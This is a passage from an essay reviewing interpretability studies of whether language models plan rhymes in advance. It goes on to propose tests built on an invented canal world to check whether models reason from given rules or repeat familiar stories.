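If scenario writing works in a similar way, a model that always tells the story of a grounded ship might also represent a strike or an attack as alternatives before it starts writing. Mode collapse in the finished texts would then be weak evidence of how many possibilities the model represents. But a rhyme leaves only a few suitable words, and the last word of a line is much simpler than the outcome of a crisis with several actors. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems, and they report that their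 method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Later studies of planning in rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that outsiders can't reproduce the work on Claude because its developer has not released the model. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme, they computed the average difference in internal activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single point near the end of the first line. When they pushed one model towards words like "light", its second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

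Changing the activity at this one point changed the rhyme in most of the models, and often the words leading up to it. The researchers also took second lines that the models had written without interference, removed the final word and hid the first line. Every model then restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal and present even in models with a billion parameters.

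Two other studies set a stricter standard and found much less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also causes the model to write earlier words that suit that word. They argue that being able to read a future word from the model's internal numbers is not enough, because a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but doesn't need to plan.

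One test asks a model what someone who handles financial records is. To answer "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Researchers studied the internal features of five Qwen3 models, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where needed. When they switched off its features for words such as "accountant", it chose "an" less often. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

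Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared Qwen3, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a simple program could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. The researchers then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the second line took on the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time (uncertainty range 48 to 78 per cent). In the other models it almost never did. They kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, so the information at the line break was present but had little effect.

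The studies reach conflicting results partly because they intervene at different points. In most of Maar's models, intervening worked best at the last word of the first line. Changing the model's record of that word may have much the same effect as changing the word on the page, which would alter the rhyme even without a plan. The restored rhymes are better evidence because they show that the words before the ending were already leading to it. The results suggest that some models prepare an ending in advance, but that this ability varies between models and can't be assumed for a new one.

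These follow-ups mainly tested whether a model represents one rhyme in advance, so the evidence that it represents several possible endings at once still comes mostly from the Claude study. To test this for scenarios, researchers could look for features such as "strike", "attack" and "toll rise" before an open model starts its story. They would then suppress the most active feature and check whether the cause, the responses and the outcome all change to fit another. If only the name of the cause changed and the ships still went round the Cape, the features would be labels for the cause rather than different courses of events.

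### Why invented worlds help

Leakage can affect all these methods when the subject is a real canal. Even features for "strike" and "delay" may activate together only because the words often appear together. The taxi and orbit studies avoid this problem because the researchers made all the training data. An examiner testing a large language model can instead invent a world whose rules contradict the usual story.

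Suppose an examiner invents a canal in which each passing ship makes the channel deeper. After ten days without traffic, the channel becomes too shallow for any ship and stays closed until the spring flood. The examiner asks what would happen if the pilots went on strike for nine days, and separately, what would happen if the strike lasted eleven. Ships can return after the nine-day strike, but after the eleven-day strike they have to wait for the flood. A model that relies on familiar stories would probably write that in both cases traffic recovers soon after the pilots return.

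The same rules have less obvious consequences. A rise in tolls could close the canal by driving away enough ships, even if nothing blocked it. During a war, the canal's owner might pay empty ships to pass through, which would make little sense for a real canal. Scenarios like these would be better evidence of reasoning from the rules than a polished account of a grounded ship. A good test also needs familiar details that could lead the model to repeat the usual story. If the examiner only renamed Egypt and the Red Sea, the model could translate the names back and tell that story.

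The model might still answer wrongly because the rules were too long or too hard to follow. To check this, the examiner should ask equally complicated questions about a canal with ordinary rules, and give both sets of questions to people as well. If people do about equally well on both but the model does much worse on the invented canal, the model probably depends on familiar text. The examiner also needs new worlds for each round of tests, since published ones can end up in training data. A program can generate the rules.

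As with the logic puzzles, success would show only that a model can use the rules it is given, not that it has a good theory of real shipping. A harder test would leave out the rule about depth and provide only a logbook of traffic, water levels and closures. The model would then have to work out the rule before it could write scenarios that follow from it.

An invented world also lets the examiner use all three methods on the same model, because the true rules are known. The model can write the canal's rules as a formal game, and a program can compare them with the true rules. The examiner can then change a premise, for example by halving the time before the channel becomes too shallow, and see how the model revises its scenarios. If the model is open, researchers can look for an internal record of how many days have passed without a ship. Changing that record from nine to eleven, while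 leaving the text the same, should make the model write that the canal stays closed.
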